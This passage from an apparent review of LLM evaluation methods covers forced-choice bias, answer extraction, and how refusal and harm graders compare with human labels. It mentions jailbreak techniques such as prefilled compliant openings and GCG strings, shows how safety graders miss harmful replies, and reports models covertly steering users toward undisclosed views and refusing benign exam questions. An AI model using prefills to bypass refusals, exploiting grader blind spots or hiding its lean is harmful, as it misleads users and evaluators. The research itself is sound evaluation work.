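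Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement in the second row to the removal of weak preferences. A model forced to choose between two values it treats as equal gives an arbitrary answer, which adds noise to the ranking. The third row probably reflects a lack of data more than a conflict between words and actions. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so if a model is asked about each pair once and is neutral 95% of the time, only six choices are left to rank all 16 values. Some models were also neutral in nearly all the dilemmas, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded those that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

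### How dropping neutral answers can reorder a ranking

Suppose a model compares each of three values with other values 20 times. In the table, a value's win rate is the number of times the model chose it divided by the number of times the model chose either side. Its net score is the number of times the model chose it minus the number of times the model rejected it, divided by all 20 comparisons.

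| Value | Chosen | Rejected | Neutral | Win rate without neutral answers | Net score with neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 18 | 100% | 0.10 |
| Truthfulness | 12 | 4 | 4 | 75% | 0.40 |
| Creativity | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 0.00 |

Privacy ranks first by win rate, which excludes neutral answers, but that ranking is based on two choices. The net score includes neutral answers and puts truthfulness first and privacy second. The win rate measures the direction of the model's preference when it has one, while the net score also accounts for how often it has one. Both measures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only the win-rate ranking would think that privacy is the model's top priority.

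Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, use a measure of political bias that keeps neutral answers in the denominator. For statements from one side of politics, it is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of replies that agree, disagree and stay neutral. A model that agrees with 4 left-wing statements, disagrees with 1 and is neutral on 95 gets a score of 0.03. Dropping the neutral replies would raise this to 0.6 and make an almost impartial model look strongly left-wing.

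Excluding refusals can also bias results if a model refuses some kinds of question more often than others. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave models political questions preceded by a short description of the user. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned a usable rating for only 59% of these prompts, and ratings were missing more often when the user was described as conservative. An average over the usable ratings would have overrepresented its replies to liberal users, so the researchers left the model out of that analysis.

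### Option order

A model's choice can also depend on the order and labels of the options. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this as background to its own test of cultural values. In one experiment it describes, by Zheng and colleagues, LLaMA-30B chose option A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8% of the time on a balanced set of 1,000 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. The preference shrank greatly when the letters were removed but changed little when they were moved to other positions, so it was mostly for the letter itself.

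Zheng and colleagues used knowledge questions, where what a model has learned about the subject can counteract its bias toward a particular option letter, but survey questions have no correct answer to offset that bias. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), changing the order of the options in opinion questions shifted Llama 2 7B's answers by about 25 points and Llama 2 13B's by about 46. Adding or removing a middle option shifted them by less than 4 points.

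The standard remedy for option-order bias is to repeat each question with the options in different orders and average the results. This doubles the number of queries for a two-option question. According to Didenko and colleagues, methods that need fewer queries, such as telling the model that the order is random or letting it reason first, don't remove the bias.

Averaging a model's answers over both answer orders cancels its bias toward one position but doesn't recover its preference. A model that always picks A will answer "yes" every time in one order and "no" every time in the other, which averages to 50% "yes". A model with no preference between the answers would also average 50%.

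### Do fixed answers exaggerate or hide a model's views?

Didenko and colleagues conclude that forced choice changes what models express, but that researchers disagree about the direction of the change. In one study they cite, models' forced-choice answers were almost random. In another, cultural differences were larger when models answered freely, and in a third, the format made little difference. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

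In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau, and scored their answers by token probability. All the models had a bias towards the letter A. Averaged over option orders, the answers of models without instruction training were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. The answers of instruction-trained models varied more between questions, but even GPT-4's, which were the closest to the census, were nearer to an even spread than to the American population's answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

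Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models seem closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread, and they confirmed this pattern on large opinion surveys. The finding undermines claims that a model represents the views of a particular group. However, some questions, such as whether the respondent has recently given birth, have no true answer for a language model, so an even spread of answers to them is reasonable. The study also collected no free-text answers, so it can't show whether those would have revealed clearer views.

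*Break the Checkbox*, by Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, provides the evidence for stronger effects in open answers. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary, models' cultural alignment becomes more pronounced when they don't have to choose from a closed list. This finding is compatible with fixed answers being nearly random, because a noisy format can hide a real tendency.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found more stability. They put together about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and compared the stances in models' multiple-choice answers with those in their open answers, which Llama 3 labelled. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across the two formats. Open answers were usually somewhat less consistent across related questions than multiple-choice answers were. Models were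 also less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks.

Moore and colleagues suggest that larger models may lack some of the instability that earlier studies found in small ones. They also included many questions on which nearly everyone agrees, which makes consistency easier. They reduced each open answer to a stance such as "supports" or "opposes", which they acknowledge may miss much of the answer's complexity.

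More recent evidence lies between these positions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues paired multiple-choice and open answers from seven open-weight models on political topics. The scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Neither format was consistently more sensitive to question wording. Replacing a term such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" had a larger effect in multiple choice for nine of ten models, while adding a politically loaded premise had a larger effect in open text for eight of ten. Faulborn and colleagues analysed 88,110 replies from 11 models and also found that requiring a five-point rating shifted measured bias considerably, but in no consistent direction.

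Open answers are an unstable standard for judging fixed ones. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short decisions about everyday dilemmas with long answers containing 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The preferences they inferred from the short and long answers correlated only weakly, and long answers of different lengths often disagreed too. Part of the mismatch may come from the measurement, because they inferred preferences from the chosen action in short answers but from the order of the arguments in long ones. Their models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

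### Does a forced choice reveal a hidden lean?

Defenders of forced choice can reply that a model trained to say it has no opinions could still favour one side when it gives advice. An evaluator who accepts its neutral answers would miss this.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested this idea on six models with 220 contested questions. They first asked each model which side it would take if it had to choose. In separate conversations, a user said they had been asked the same question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through. Two grader models scored each reply from −4 to +4 by which side it supported.

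The table shows the results for the 50 questions on public policy. The pull is the average score of the replies to users on both sides. Positive numbers mean support for the model's own forced choice.

| Model | Strength of forced answer (0 to 4) | Pull towards that side in later replies | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 88% |
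| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 89% |

When a user asks for help, Muse and Sonnet both usually reach no verdict. When forced to choose, however, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse's usual replies conceal strong views, while Sonnet mostly has weak ones.

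Muse took stronger positions than Sonnet when forced to choose, but those positions had no detectable effect on its policy advice, while Sonnet's weaker positions had a small but measurable effect. An evaluator who used the forced answers to predict which model would steer users on policy would have wrongly picked Muse.

The hidden lean matters more on moral dilemmas, where all six models favoured their own side more than four times as strongly as they did on public policy. Across all topics, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's forced choice, and 16% when the two agreed. In 85% of all replies that criticised the user's position, the model did not mention having a view of its own.

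Pradhan and colleagues also looked in the internal activations of the three open-weight models for the positions the models gave when forced to choose. They trained a simple classifier to detect from these activations whether a model agreed with the side in the prompt. On policy questions, Ministral almost always followed the user's lean, but the classifier still identified its own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Changing the activations in the opposite direction reversed the advice in two of the three models. This is good evidence that a forced answer can reflect something present outside the forced prompt, although the classifier may partly detect a more general feature of the model's persona.

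The study's forced-choice prompt allowed a free-text answer with reasons. The results therefore support forcing a model to take a side, but they don't show that lettered options would accurately measure which side it takes. Pradhan and colleagues used one English prompt for each situation and did not check the graders' scores against human labels.

### What each format can show

A forced choice shows which side a model takes when it must pick one. It is most useful for comparing models that answer the same questions. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option scenarios and changed the role, topic, language and sampling temperature. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, even though individual scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. But the study used only one answer format, and other research it cites found almost no correlation (0.04) between the same models' questionnaire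 answers and their free-text responses to situations.

A forced choice can't show how often a model would take a side on its own because, as with forced choices between harmful options, the model has no valid way to decline. A neutral option makes this measurable, but the reason for a neutral answer may still be unclear. The model may treat both sides as equal, the answer may depend on details missing from the question, or training may have taught the model to avoid opinions. Separate options such as "Equal Preference" and "Depends" help distinguish the first two reasons, though a model trained to avoid opinions could choose either.

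Open answers are closest to ordinary use and can express conditions and doubts that no list of options would cover. But they need a grader, and they depend on the task in the prompt. Changing only the type of text requested made GPT-3.5 contradict itself on 13 of the 62 Political Compass propositions and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the situations that worry evaluators and limiting any claim to those situations. For example, a test of political essays supports a claim about the model as a writing aid but is weak evidence of the advice it would give an undecided voter.

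## Studies that score the same answers in different ways

Two evaluators can score the same reply differently. Researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly with exam questions and opinion polls. Nearly all of these studies concern accuracy rather than safety, because an exam has an answer key and a person can quickly check which option a reply chose. The earliest compared token-probability scoring with the answers that models wrote.

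### Token probabilities and written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys. They asked each model every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. For each reply, they recorded the option letter with the highest probability as the first token and the option chosen in the written text, which a trained classifier identified. The mismatch rate is the share of cases in which the two differ.

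The answer chosen by token probability differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Stricter instructions reduced these mismatches for five of the six models, but some remained even when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. Refusals caused many of them. Llama 2 7B refused in 51.4% of its written replies. Santurkar and colleagues, who turned the surveys into prompts in 2023, reported few refusals, but their token-probability scoring left out the "Refused" option.

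Mismatches also occurred without refusals. When the prompt included an example ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring selected C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, up from 32% under the strictest instruction. The model's written answers varied much more, so an evaluator who looked only at the first token would have mistaken a letter copied from the example for an opinion.

The table shows the same comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The figures for Gemma 7B come from the follow-up study *Look at the Text*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024).

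| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

First-token scoring gave every model too low a score, and Gemma 7B's was more than 20 points too low. Mixtral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, even though the two methods recorded different answers on 9% of the questions.

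The follow-up by Wang and colleagues tested whether the first token or the written answer is more stable when the question changes slightly. They added typos, swapped words and reordered the options. They also adjusted the token scoring to how each model usually began its replies. For example, they read Gemma's third token because its replies usually began with "Answer:". They measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes and 1 if it splits evenly between two options. When the options were reordered, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 1.04 for the first token and 0.68 for the written answer. For Mistral 7B, whose first token and written answer seldom differed, it was 0.52 for both.

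Some of Llama 2 7B's consistency in its written answers probably comes from refusals. A model that refuses every version of a question gives the same answer each time, so it gets a perfect consistency score.

### Starting the reply for the model

Writing the start of the model's reply for it can reduce the mismatch. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight open models on 14 benchmarks, using the standard opening "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Gains in average accuracy ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 points for Gemma 2 9B. On MMLU, Gemma improved almost as much when the prompt simply told it to answer only with one of the options. It scored 34% by default, 70% with that instruction, and 72% with the prepared opening.

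The opening changed the first token much more than it changed the score. Llama 3.1 8B's most probable first token was a valid option on only 9.5% of MMLU questions without the opening and on 99.3% with it. But the score under standard scoring, which compares only the option letters, rose only from 63% to 68%. So comparing the letters' probabilities gave most of the score reached with the opening, even though the most probable first token was usually not a valid option. This is some evidence that the relative probabilities of improbable tokens can be informative, at least on questions the model is unlikely to refuse.

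Writing the opening of a model's answer for it is a poor remedy in safety tests. Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attackers, who use openings such as "Sure! Here's the answer" to get past a model's refusals. A safety test that used it would measure what the model does after the evaluator has written the start of a compliant answer.

Sometimes a model's first token answers a different question from the one being scored. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a text, then a multiple-choice question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In the same prompt, they then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly, and permitted the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the multiple-choice question. In one set of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's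 most probable first token was an answer letter 118 times, and the five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of less than one in 100 trillion.

Token-probability scoring still produced a forecast, because it rescales the five probabilities however small they are. To test the forecasts, Guo and colleagues had the same model answer each question from the note alone. They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the forecasts separated its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The average AUC was 0.49. It rose to 0.62 when they opened the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Even then, the forecasts had a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50%.

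A very low total probability for the permitted answers is a warning sign, but the score may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined lm-polygraph, a software library that estimates a model's confidence in its own answer. The library asks the model whether the answer is true and, by default, uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Both "True" and "False" were extremely improbable on the questions they tried. The default score was no better than guessing, with an average AUC of 0.50 on MMLU and 0.47 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Comparing the probability of "True" only with that of "False" raised these figures to 0.66 and 0.86. Evaluators therefore have to check a score against the outcome it is supposed to predict.

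The same fault could affect model graders when software reads their verdicts from a single token. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of the 131 model-grader configurations in the evaluation software OpenCompass quote a lettered question and take the grader's first A or B as its verdict. If the grader started by answering the quoted question, the software would mistake an answer of A or B for a grade.

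Spaces can also change scores, because many vocabularies treat a letter with a space before it as a different token from the letter alone. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in which the handling of spaces changed accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models. When Guo and colleagues tested the grading prompt G-Eval, adding a space before each of the five possible ratings made all five start with the same token, so first-token scoring gave every text the same rating on all seven models.

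### Extraction rules for written replies

Reading the written reply avoids these problems, but it requires a reliable way to extract the answer. To choose one, Wang and colleagues labelled replies to the opinion questions by hand and compared several extractors with the labels. Simple string matching was right 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four examples in its prompt. After training on 80 labelled replies, it was right 96% of the time, rising to 99% with 1,000.

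*xFinder* (2024) applied the same idea more widely, training small models to extract answers and comparing them with the regular expressions in three common evaluation frameworks. The smaller model, with half a billion parameters, extracted answers correctly 93% to 98% of the time in every category of the main test. A model 16 times as large improved on this by at most half a percentage point.

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods with human labels on 1,000 replies to multiple-choice questions. Fixed rules tended to underrate models because they missed correct answers in unexpected wording. The trained extractor xFinder sometimes assigned an option to a reply that had not validly chosen one, and sometimes solved the question itself, which credits the tested model with an answer it never gave.

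Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off in the prompt. Prescribing a strict answer format leads to fewer extraction mistakes, but it gives the model less room to reason, so the model reasons worse than when it can write freely.

Other researchers disagree about whether it is safer to score answers with a rule or a grader model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 36 models on 15 tasks and found that scores based on matching words correlate poorly with human judgement. It proposes a small model that classifies a reply as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. This model beat word matching and performed as well as much larger graders. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report for a European language model, supports its choice of a grader model with a similar check. A person labelled 1,200 replies from three models on four exams, and the researchers compared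 those labels with the scores from a regular expression and a grader.

*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) returned to a fixed rule for scoring a multilingual version of MMLU after human checks showed that its grader model credited too many answers. The first step was to search for an option letter followed by punctuation. If there was none, the second step was to accept a letter that stood alone on the first line. Of 345,600 replies, the first step matched 94.1%, the second matched another 4.3%, and 1.5% had no extractable answer.

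The rule probably worked so well because most replies followed the requested format. The published rates of missed answers range from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages, so missed answers alone cannot have shifted the comparison of any two languages by more than 2.3 points. This limit doesn't cover replies from which the rule extracted the wrong letter.

### Replies that contain long reasoning

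Models that reason at length are harder to score because their replies often discuss several options before giving an answer. If a reply discusses B before ending with C, a rule that takes the first option letter will record B. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) studied this problem in three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The models' accuracy on MMLU depended on the extraction algorithm, partly because a reply counted as incorrect if the algorithm found no answer.

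The study proposes answer regeneration, in which the model receives its earlier output with a prompt for the answer and writes a short new reply that is easy to read. But the second reply may contain a different answer from the first. The model may correct a mistake or, if it ran out of tokens the first time, give an answer it had not yet reached. A higher score after regeneration may therefore come partly from the model's extra work on the question.

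*SEPAL* (2026), a study of models that work together, extracts answers with an ordered set of rules, which avoids a second model call. The extractor first removes the separate reasoning block, then searches for an explicit final answer near the end of the reply. It tries weaker patterns only if that search fails, and it takes the last match for the strongest pattern found. The extractor's tests include replies that mention "yes" or "no" in an explanation without giving either as the answer.

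During development, the *SEPAL* researchers found that their rule for yes-or-no questions missed answers such as "A: Yes". They corrected the rule and, because they had kept the raw outputs, re-scored every affected reply without generating new ones. Each results file records which version of the extractor produced it, so that old and new scores do not get mixed up.

### False differences between conditions

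Extraction errors, like grader errors, can create false differences when they are more common in one condition than in another.

Experiments on reply length are especially vulnerable to answer-extraction errors. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tests how models perform when they must compress their replies. One of its prompts allows only nouns and main verbs, and another forbids verbs. Both require a last line that starts with "Answer:", which a simple rule can easily find. The same rule is more likely to fail on a long reply in ordinary prose, particularly if the model mentions several candidate answers or omits the final line.

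Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems whether it writes long or short replies. If the extractor finds an answer in 85% of the long replies and 98% of the short ones, regardless of whether the answers are right, and invalid responses count as incorrect, the measured accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 0.85 = 68\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.80 \times 0.98 \approx 78\%$$

An evaluator would conclude that brevity improves reasoning by ten points, although it has no effect. Excluding invalid responses would bring the score back to 80% in both conditions, but only because in this example a response's validity is unrelated to whether its answer is correct. If the longest and most confusing replies came from the hardest problems, excluding them would make long replies look more accurate than they are.

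In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the first rule for extracting Korean answers failed on nearly all of Gemma-3-4B-It's replies. After the researchers improved the rule and re-scored all the models' replies, it failed on fewer than 15% for each model. The re-scoring showed that the original gap in failure rates between Korean and English came mostly from the extractor, not from the model's Korean.

A better extraction rule did not remove every difference, and some of those that remained appear to be real. The researchers inspected 160 of the remaining failures and judged that extraction errors were unlikely to explain the changes in model rankings. The rankings changed in English as well as in Korean. Among the 15 models in the study, 29.5% of pairs swapped places between English questions about science and English questions about art and sport.

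### Is sensitivity to prompt format real?

Small changes to a prompt can also produce large changes in the score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues varied formatting details that did not change a task's meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 points between formats. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so using a single fixed prompt could favour some models by accident.

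Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of models' sensitivity to prompt changes comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt. For multiple-choice questions, they compared token-probability scoring with a grader model that read the written answers. With token-probability scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, ranged from 25% to 90% between prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the grader, the standard deviation was half a point.

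The ranking of models also became more stable. The table shows how closely the rankings from different prompts agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. The first three rows cover the same four open models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Token probabilities or fixed rule | Grader model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
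| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row indicates that a fixed rule can be as stable as a grader if it suits the task. The rule for MATH, a set of competition problems, recognises different ways of writing the same number or formula. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the grader hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact, but their human check supports a weaker claim. People labelled Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice benchmark under all 12 prompts. Gemma was either always right or always wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. On the other 48%, whether Gemma was right depended on the wording of the prompt. The average score can stay stable despite these changes, because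 gains and losses can cancel out.

The study also does not directly refute the results of Sclar and colleagues, because it did not re-score their outputs. It used newer models trained to follow instructions, and it paraphrased prompts instead of systematically changing their spacing and punctuation. Its results make it plausible that rigid scoring caused part of the 76-point spread, but they do not show how much.

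### Which comparisons kept the replies fixed

Only some of these comparisons are true re-scoring. The table lists what else changed in the others.

| Comparison | Re-scoring? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities against written answers (Wang and colleagues) | No | The two methods read different outputs from the same prompt |
| Prepared opening (Cappelletti and colleagues) | No | The model continued from added text |
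| Extractors or graders against human labels (Molfese and colleagues, *EuroLLM-22B*) | Yes | Nothing |
| Corrected extraction rule (*SEPAL*, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*) | Yes | Nothing |
| Different extraction algorithms (*Finding Answers in Thought Matters*) | Yes | Nothing |
| Regenerated answers (*Finding Answers in Thought Matters*) | No | The model wrote a new reply |
| Rule against grader on multiple-choice tests (Hua and colleagues) | No | The rule used token probabilities, the grader used text |
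| Rule against grader on open-ended tests (Hua and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing |
| Different prompt formats (Sclar and colleagues) | No | The model answered new prompts |

The largest figures in this literature, such as the 76-point spread between formats and Gemma 2's 65-point range on ARC-Challenge, come from comparisons that changed more than the scoring, so they should not be read as estimates of extraction error alone. Kurt's re-scoring of Llama 3 8B's replies, which moved a score by up to 26 points, better isolates the effect of an extraction rule.

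### Consequences for safety scores

Scoring fails in the same ways in safety tests, but the size of these errors can't be applied to them because it depends on the model, the prompt and the extractor. Many of the results also come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. How the errors affect a safety score depends on what the test measures. In a test of dangerous knowledge, missed correct answers make a model look safer. Berriche and colleagues found such extraction faults in cybersecurity benchmarks.

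Token-probability scoring underrated Llama 2 7B on the MMLU exam as a whole, but refusals can reverse the direction of this error. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model refused all 895 questions in the subject "moral scenarios", apparently because the descriptions of wrongdoing triggered its safety training. Its written answers therefore scored zero. Token-probability scoring gave it a higher score because this method recorded a letter for every question and counted those that were right.

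A trained extractor can make a similar mistake with written text if it assigns an answer option to a refusal, as xFinder sometimes did with invalid replies. Models seldom refuse exam questions, so an extractor's accuracy on exam replies is weak evidence that it will recognise refusals. Graders of harm and refusal therefore need their own tests against human labels.

Adding a refusal option does not make token probabilities a reliable measure of refusal either. In their follow-up, Wang and colleagues added "Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer" to the MMLU questions. The first-token answer changed on up to nearly 70% of the questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, and the answers that moved to the new options were spread fairly evenly among them, as if by chance. Llama 2 7B's written refusals stayed mostly the same whether or not the options included a refusal.

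## Tests of refusal and harm graders against human labels

Because there is no answer key for whether a reply is a refusal or gives harmful help, researchers test graders by comparing their labels with human labels on a sample of replies. The human labels are an imperfect reference because careful readers sometimes disagree.

### Three kinds of grader

Phrase matching records a refusal if a reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A trained classifier is a model trained on labelled replies to give one type of verdict. A model grader is a general-purpose language model that follows a rubric (written criteria) in its prompt. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output. Of these, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used model graders, 14 used phrase matching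 and 13 used human labels, often in combination. Twenty-three of the papers did not define harm.

To see how phrase matching goes wrong, suppose a test treats cake recipes as forbidden.

| Reply to a request for a cake recipe | Careful reader | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but cake is bad for your teeth", then a complete recipe | Full help | Refusal |
| "A bowl of fresh fruit would be a better end to the meal." | Refusal | Help |
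| "Cake oven the the cake oven" | Neither | Help |

A classifier or a model grader can get all three right, but each has weaknesses. A classifier applies the categories it learned in training, and *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that a ready-made one may not recognise a particular application's refusals. A model grader is more flexible, but its grades depend on the wording of the rubric. It may also decline to grade a dangerous reply, because its developers trained it to refuse some requests.

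### Refusal labels

Most phrase-matching errors are missed refusals. For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, two people labelled 200 replies from 32 models. They agreed on 90.5% of the replies and settled the rest by discussion. The table compares three graders with the final labels.

| Grader | Refusals found (of 94) | Other replies labelled as refusals (of 106) | Resulting refusal rate |
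|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 0 | 47% |
| List of 31 phrases | 53 | 4 | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 43% |
| Trained classifier from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test | 87 | 13 | 50% |

Most of the 41 refusals that the phrase list missed used indirect language. GPT-4o labelled more replies correctly than the classifier (94% against 90%), but the classifier's refusal rate was slightly closer to the rate from human labels because its false alarms partly offset its misses. An accurate refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

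A phrase list can misrank models if it misses a larger share of refusals from some than from others. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that the share missed ranged from 7% to 30.5% between differently trained versions of a model. It was highest where the reported refusal rate was lowest, so the phrase list exaggerated the differences between versions. With these miss rates, two models that each refuse 80% of requests would appear to refuse 74% and 56%.

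XSTest, a 2024 prompt set, is a harder test of refusal graders because it mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two graders' labels for XSTest replies with labels from three of its authors. WildGuard, a trained classifier, matched the human labels on 96.3% of the replies, and phrase matching did so on 90.0%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.93 for WildGuard and 0.80 for phrase matching. These figures cover only the replies on which the annotators agreed, so they leave out the most ambiguous ones.

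Model graders can also make the opposite mistake and label too many replies as refusals, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had labelled as refusals, and rejected the label for 136 (27%) by majority vote. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) checked 100 replies, chosen mainly because they were hard to grade. Two model graders agreed on 89, and one author confirmed their label for 81 of those. In seven of the eight errors, the graders had labelled a reply as a refusal when the author judged it compliant.

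### Harm labels

Harm is harder to label than refusal because the grader also has to judge what a reply would enable someone to do. Two projects from 2024 tried to standardise this judgement. *HarmBench* collected 510 distinct harmful behaviours and trained a classifier to judge replies. *StrongREJECT* introduced an automatic grader and showed that many apparently successful attacks were "empty", meaning the model did not refuse but gave little useful content.

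*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested graders on 596 replies, each labelled by three people for HarmBench. By majority vote, 45% of the replies were harmful. The HarmBench classifier found 97% of the harmful replies but also flagged many harmless ones, so it would give an attack success rate (ASR) of about 53%. Three model graders tended to miss harm and would give ASRs of about 36%, 8% and 3% for the same replies. All three were small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the result is weak evidence about strong graders.

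The HarmBench classifier erred in the other direction when Wan and colleagues tested it on different replies. They attacked Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with GCG, a method that adds a computed string of characters to a request. One author then labelled all 1,040 replies, 48 of them (4.6%) as harmful. The table shows four of the eight graders they compared.

| Grader | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Resulting ASR |
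|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 13 of the 48 harmful replies, but its overall harm rate was only one percentage point above the rate from human labels because false positives offset the misses. It classifies the reply without the request, and it flagged many refusals that mentioned bombs. It has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of its 35 misses.

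These errors affected the two models differently. Human labelers found similar rates of harmful replies, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-2 at 4.4% and Llama-3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers could still reach opposite conclusions about which model was safer, depending on which classifier they used.

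The 1,040 replies cover a narrow range of requests, drawn from AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts in which *HarmBench* counted only 58 distinct behaviours. The labels also follow one person's definition of harm, which treats instructions for a weapon as harmful even if they would not work, but fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm.

### The wording of the rubric

The same model grader can give very different results when its instructions change. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour. They differed in whether they included an instruction to assess each claim in the reply separately and whether they gave the grader the role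 of an expert, with three wordings for each combination.

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts. Wording alone accounted for most of this range. The rate was 13.3% when the prompt asked for a claim-by-claim assessment from "an expert in AI safety assessment", and 33.3% when it described the expert as "a seasoned content safety specialist" and changed a few other phrases. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all the prompts.

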